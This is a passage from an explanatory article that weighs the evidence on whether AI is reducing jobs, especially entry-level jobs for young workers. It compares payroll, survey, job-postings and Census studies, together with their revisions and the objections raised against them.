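Goldman also counts layoffs that companies publicly blame on AI. There were 21,900 in April 2026 and about 1,200 in October, and the total since May 2023 is 208,000 (Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026). A December headline compared that total with 319,000 new data center construction jobs (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Subtracting one from the other would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoff count leaves out positions that companies decided not to fill and depends on companies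 being honest about their reasons.

### Why both EIG and Goldman could be right

A loss of 16,000 jobs a month adds up to 192,000 a year, or about 0.11% of a labor force of 170 million. Goldman's own estimate of the effect on unemployment is similar, at about 0.1 percentage points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally treats a monthly change in the national unemployment rate as statistically significant only if it is about 0.2 points or more. Averaging over a year reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the effects of interest rates, tariffs and everything else that changed that year.

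An effect concentrated among exposed workers would be easier to detect. If all 192,000 lost jobs were in the most exposed fifth of the labor force, about 34 million people, and each loss left one of those workers unemployed, the group's unemployment rate would rise by about 0.56 percentage points. That is nearly twice the 0.30-point rise EIG reported, but still too small for Anthropic's comparison to detect reliably.

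The actual rise would probably be smaller. When a company leaves a position empty, the person it would have hired may stay in their current job, take one in a less exposed occupation or go back to school. That person would not count as an unemployed worker from an exposed occupation in any of these cases.

The two results also cover different periods. EIG's data ended in early 2025, while Goldman's August estimate covers the year to mid-2026. AI could have had no noticeable effect on unemployment in the first period and a small one in the second. But if an effect of this size is too small to see clearly in the CPS, the survey cannot confirm Goldman's estimate either. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the bank separated AI's effect from other reasons why technology and marketing companies might be hiring less.

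## Is AI reducing entry-level jobs?

Employment of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how large the decline is nationally and how much of it AI has caused. The debate centers on a payroll study that three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and have since revised.

### The Stanford payroll study

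For the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's monthly payroll records. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 so that changes in ADP's client list wouldn't be mistaken for changes in employment. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by GPT-4's ratings from the Eloundou paper, then compared workers of different ages.

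Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Only about half of that gap comes from the fall in employment, and the rest comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

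Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed quintile and 6% in the whole sample, which fits EIG's finding that AI had not caused widespread job losses.

The decline among young workers came from slower hiring. The rate at which they left their jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay changed little, although the records leave out bonuses and stock.

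The study's most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from records of how people use Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to the chatbot from those where they mostly work with it. For each standard deviation increase in delegation, employment fell by about 10% among workers aged 22 to 25, by 4% among those aged 26 to 30, and by 1% or less among those over 40. Collaborative use had no such link with falling employment. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, but occupations where people delegate work to AI may differ in other ways that the comparison doesn't capture.

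### Why the 19% figure is not an update of 13% and 16%

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in jobs more exposed to AI in the August version of their paper, and raised the figure to 16% in the November version. Both headline figures adjusted for firm-level shocks by comparing more and less exposed young workers within the same firm.

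Suppose a software company cuts its young staff by 20% in every occupation, while a hotel chain expands its young staff by 10% in every occupation. Most of the software company's workers are in exposed occupations and most of the hotel chain's are not, so a simple comparison shows exposed workers falling behind. A within-firm comparison shows no gap, because each firm changed its exposed and unexposed staff by the same percentage. The 19% figure comes from a simple comparison, so it includes differences between firms. On that measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and grew by 4 points over the next 11 months.

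The change of headline also matters because the within-firm result has weakened. For the 2026 revision, the team improved how it matched ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations from workers' own records. Under the original rules for which firms to include, the decline in the most exposed quintile is now about 5%, down from about 12% in August 2025, and is no longer statistically significant. In the second most exposed quintile, the decline is still about 13% and significant.

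A looser rule for including firms gives significant declines of about 7% in the most exposed quintile and 11% in the second most exposed. The within-firm evidence therefore still points to a decline, but we would expect the most exposed group to have the larger one if exposure scores closely tracked AI's effect. The three economists write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

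### Do EIG's findings contradict Stanford's?

Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in 2025 that unemployment was rising slowly among young workers and recent graduates, whether or not they were exposed to AI. That is compatible with a large fall in entry-level hiring. Suppose firms that normally hire 100 graduates as junior analysts hire only 80. Of the other 20, some take jobs in shops, some go to graduate school and some keep looking for work. Stanford's method would show 20 fewer analysts. In the CPS, the shop workers are employed, the students are outside the labor force, and the job seekers are classified by their last job, such as waiting tables. None of them raises the unemployment rate for analysts. For this reason, Atkinson and Yamco, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, chose not to sort unemployed people by AI exposure in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations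 with high AI exposure*.

In March 2026, Adam Ozimek and Goldschlag argued in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* that the unemployment rate had made graduates seem worse off than other young people. They said many young people without degrees had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. The employment rate avoids this problem because it measures the share of the whole age group that has a job.

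Employment rates had fallen for people aged 22 to 25 with and without degrees, and slightly more for those without. Leaving out students barely changed the result. Ozimek and Goldschlag concluded that the pattern did not fit the idea that AI was replacing graduates, and that the unanswered question was why young people in general were falling behind.

But some jobs with relatively high AI exposure scores, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk, employ many people without degrees. In the ADP data, the gap between more and less exposed young workers also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates. Ozimek and Goldschlag reply that jobs AI could plausibly take from less educated workers are too rare to matter much. Their examples, customer service and data entry, made up 2.9% of young workers' employment in 2018–21, but that figure leaves out tellers,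 receptionists and bookkeeping clerks.

AI could also hurt people who would never have worked in an exposed occupation. A reader of the EIG post suggested that graduates who cannot find professional work may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees. If so, comparing the two groups would understate AI's effect.

The studies are harder to reconcile on less exposed workers. The Stanford study found that employment among these workers grew by 10%, which seems to conflict with the falling employment rate among young people without degrees. This may be partly because the ADP sample includes only firms that stayed in business and remained ADP clients throughout the study period, and these firms grew faster than employers nationally.

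### How large is the national decline?

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. From 2022 to 2024, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The gap in the ADP data over the same period was 13.2 points.

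Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced most of the difference to particular industries. In professional services, information and finance, the gap is similar in both sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's payroll data. In education, health and public administration, the survey shows exposed young workers doing far better than unexposed ones, while ADP's data show them doing slightly worse. The Census Bureau had also changed how it weights the survey to match the population. Without those weights, the survey's national gap doubles to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

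These comparisons support a real decline in white-collar industries but not a 19% shortfall nationwide. Some young people who could not get jobs at ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms, may have found similar work elsewhere.

The Dallas Fed study also suggests a modest national effect. Atkinson and Yamco used CPS data on workers aged 20 to 24, averaged over twelve months to reduce noise. The share of young people's employment in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Even if everyone behind that 0.9-point decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 points.

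Like the Stanford researchers, Atkinson and Yamco found no increase in layoffs. Young people entering the labor force became less likely to find work immediately in occupations more exposed to AI, while their chances in the least exposed occupations held steady. Atkinson and Yamco checked earlier business cycles and found that this was not the usual pattern in a slowdown.

Government employment records point to a larger decline. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, compares industries within each state instead of occupations. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12%, after statistical adjustments, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. This makes it less likely that Stanford's result comes only from the particular firms in ADP's data.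 But an industry includes many occupations, so the 12% figure does not show whether the decline was in jobs that AI can do.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

*Looking for the Ladder*, a guest essay by two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), makes the most developed argument against AI as the main cause. EIG published the essay in January 2026, and it responds to the first version of the Stanford study. Google has an interest in the answer because it sells AI, but others can check the argument against public evidence.

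Iscenko and Curto Millet analyzed 238 million online job postings from the data company Lightcast, using the same exposure scores as Stanford. Postings for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile, compared with under 2% in the least exposed, are in information, finance and professional services, which the essay describes as especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

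They also argue that firms could not have replaced workers with AI so quickly. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI did not release a business version of ChatGPT until that August.

The essay explains why a general hiring slowdown would hit the youngest group hardest. If an occupation has 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, the 22–25 group has 400 workers. If firms then stop hiring for a year but lay nobody off, the 25-year-olds leave that group and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so it shrinks to 300, a fall of 25%. The number aged 26 to 30 stays at 500, because the former 25-year-olds replace the people who turn 31.

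A hiring freeze explains the age pattern without AI, but it doesn't explain why firms would cut hiring more in occupations exposed to AI. If people enter two occupations at the same age, an equal hiring freeze in both shrinks the youngest group equally.

Differences in starting age complicate the comparison, because many less exposed jobs don't require a degree. If workers in an occupation start at 18, a one-year hiring freeze won't shrink its 22–25 group, because its 21-year-olds will replace the people leaving that group. A freeze that affects all occupations equally could therefore create a gap between more and less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations with few graduates. They also found that hiring rates for more and less exposed young workers had diverged since 2022.

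Two other studies support the essay's account of the timing. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, describe research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that also found postings for exposed occupations declining before ChatGPT. Postings for junior and senior roles fell at similar rates, as Iscenko and Curto Millet had found. This is evidence that firms were not targeting junior roles in particular, but both teams used Lightcast data, so any flaw in the data could affect both results.

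Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance claims, which are independent of job postings. The risk of being on unemployment benefits began rising in AI-exposed occupations in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. This risk closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and once they accounted for that rate, ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. But the data cover only one major rise in interest rates, so anything else that changed in 2022, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, could explain the pattern equally well. Frank and colleagues say they cannot tell these causes apart.

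People looking for their first job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits, so the team also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. They were also entering fewer highly paid jobs, which suggests that the problem was not specific to AI. The LinkedIn data end in 2024 and the benefits data in October 2025, so neither can explain why Stanford's gap kept growing in 2026.

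### Stanford's reply

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted part of the objection in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. When they compared workers within firms, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they wrote that factors other than AI probably caused at least some of the earlier decline. The later date makes their account more plausible, because firms had more time to adopt AI. It also means the simple comparison, which starts in November 2022, probably includes losses that AI did not cause.

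The Stanford team rejected interest rates as the main explanation. Both the Stanford team and the Google economists cite a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues. The Google economists point to its finding that workers with easily automated tasks suffer more when rates rise. The Stanford team matched the study's estimates to AI exposure scores and found that exposed occupations are less sensitive to interest rates on average, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little AI exposure. The study's estimates predate 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

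The table shows how adjusting for other differences between occupations changes the August 2026 study's estimate of the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles. It covers workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026. The 95% margins of error are based on the study's standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
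| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. This may be because something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young people in graduate occupations. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed quintile. By contrast, in Dominski and Lee's study of workers of all ages, adjusting for education and other characteristics strengthened the link between AI and unemployment.

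The pandemic boom can explain only part of the decline. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting earlier overhiring, the decline should have stopped there, but relative employment fell about another 17 points. It was still falling in mid-2026, after interest rates had begun to come down.

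Tucker's results give each side some support. Hiring of young workers in exposed industries dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and interest rates account for at most a quarter of the relative fall in employment up to mid-2025. But some of his estimates show trends changing around the start of the pandemic. It is also hard to explain an immediate drop by AI replacing workers, since few firms were using it. Firms may have paused hiring because they expected AI to improve, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who learned more about AI's abilities did not change their hiring plans.

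### The latest data

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the ADP figures monthly on its Canaries Dashboard. The October 21, 2026 update reports that early-career employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen further, with weaker signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. Its figures for men and women aged 22 to 25 also show declining employment in less exposed jobs.

| Annual change in employment | Since November 2022 | Past year |
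|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed quintile | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed quintile | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed quintile | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed quintile | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Employment in the most exposed jobs shrank faster over the past year than its average since 2022, but growth in the least exposed jobs slowed even more. The gap between the two growth rates therefore narrowed from 5.8 to 1.8 percentage points for women and from 5.2 to 4.2 points for men. This looks more like the general weakness among young people that Ozimek and Goldschlag described. But the least exposed quintile has only about 6% of the sample's workers, so changes at a few large employers could substantially affect its figures.
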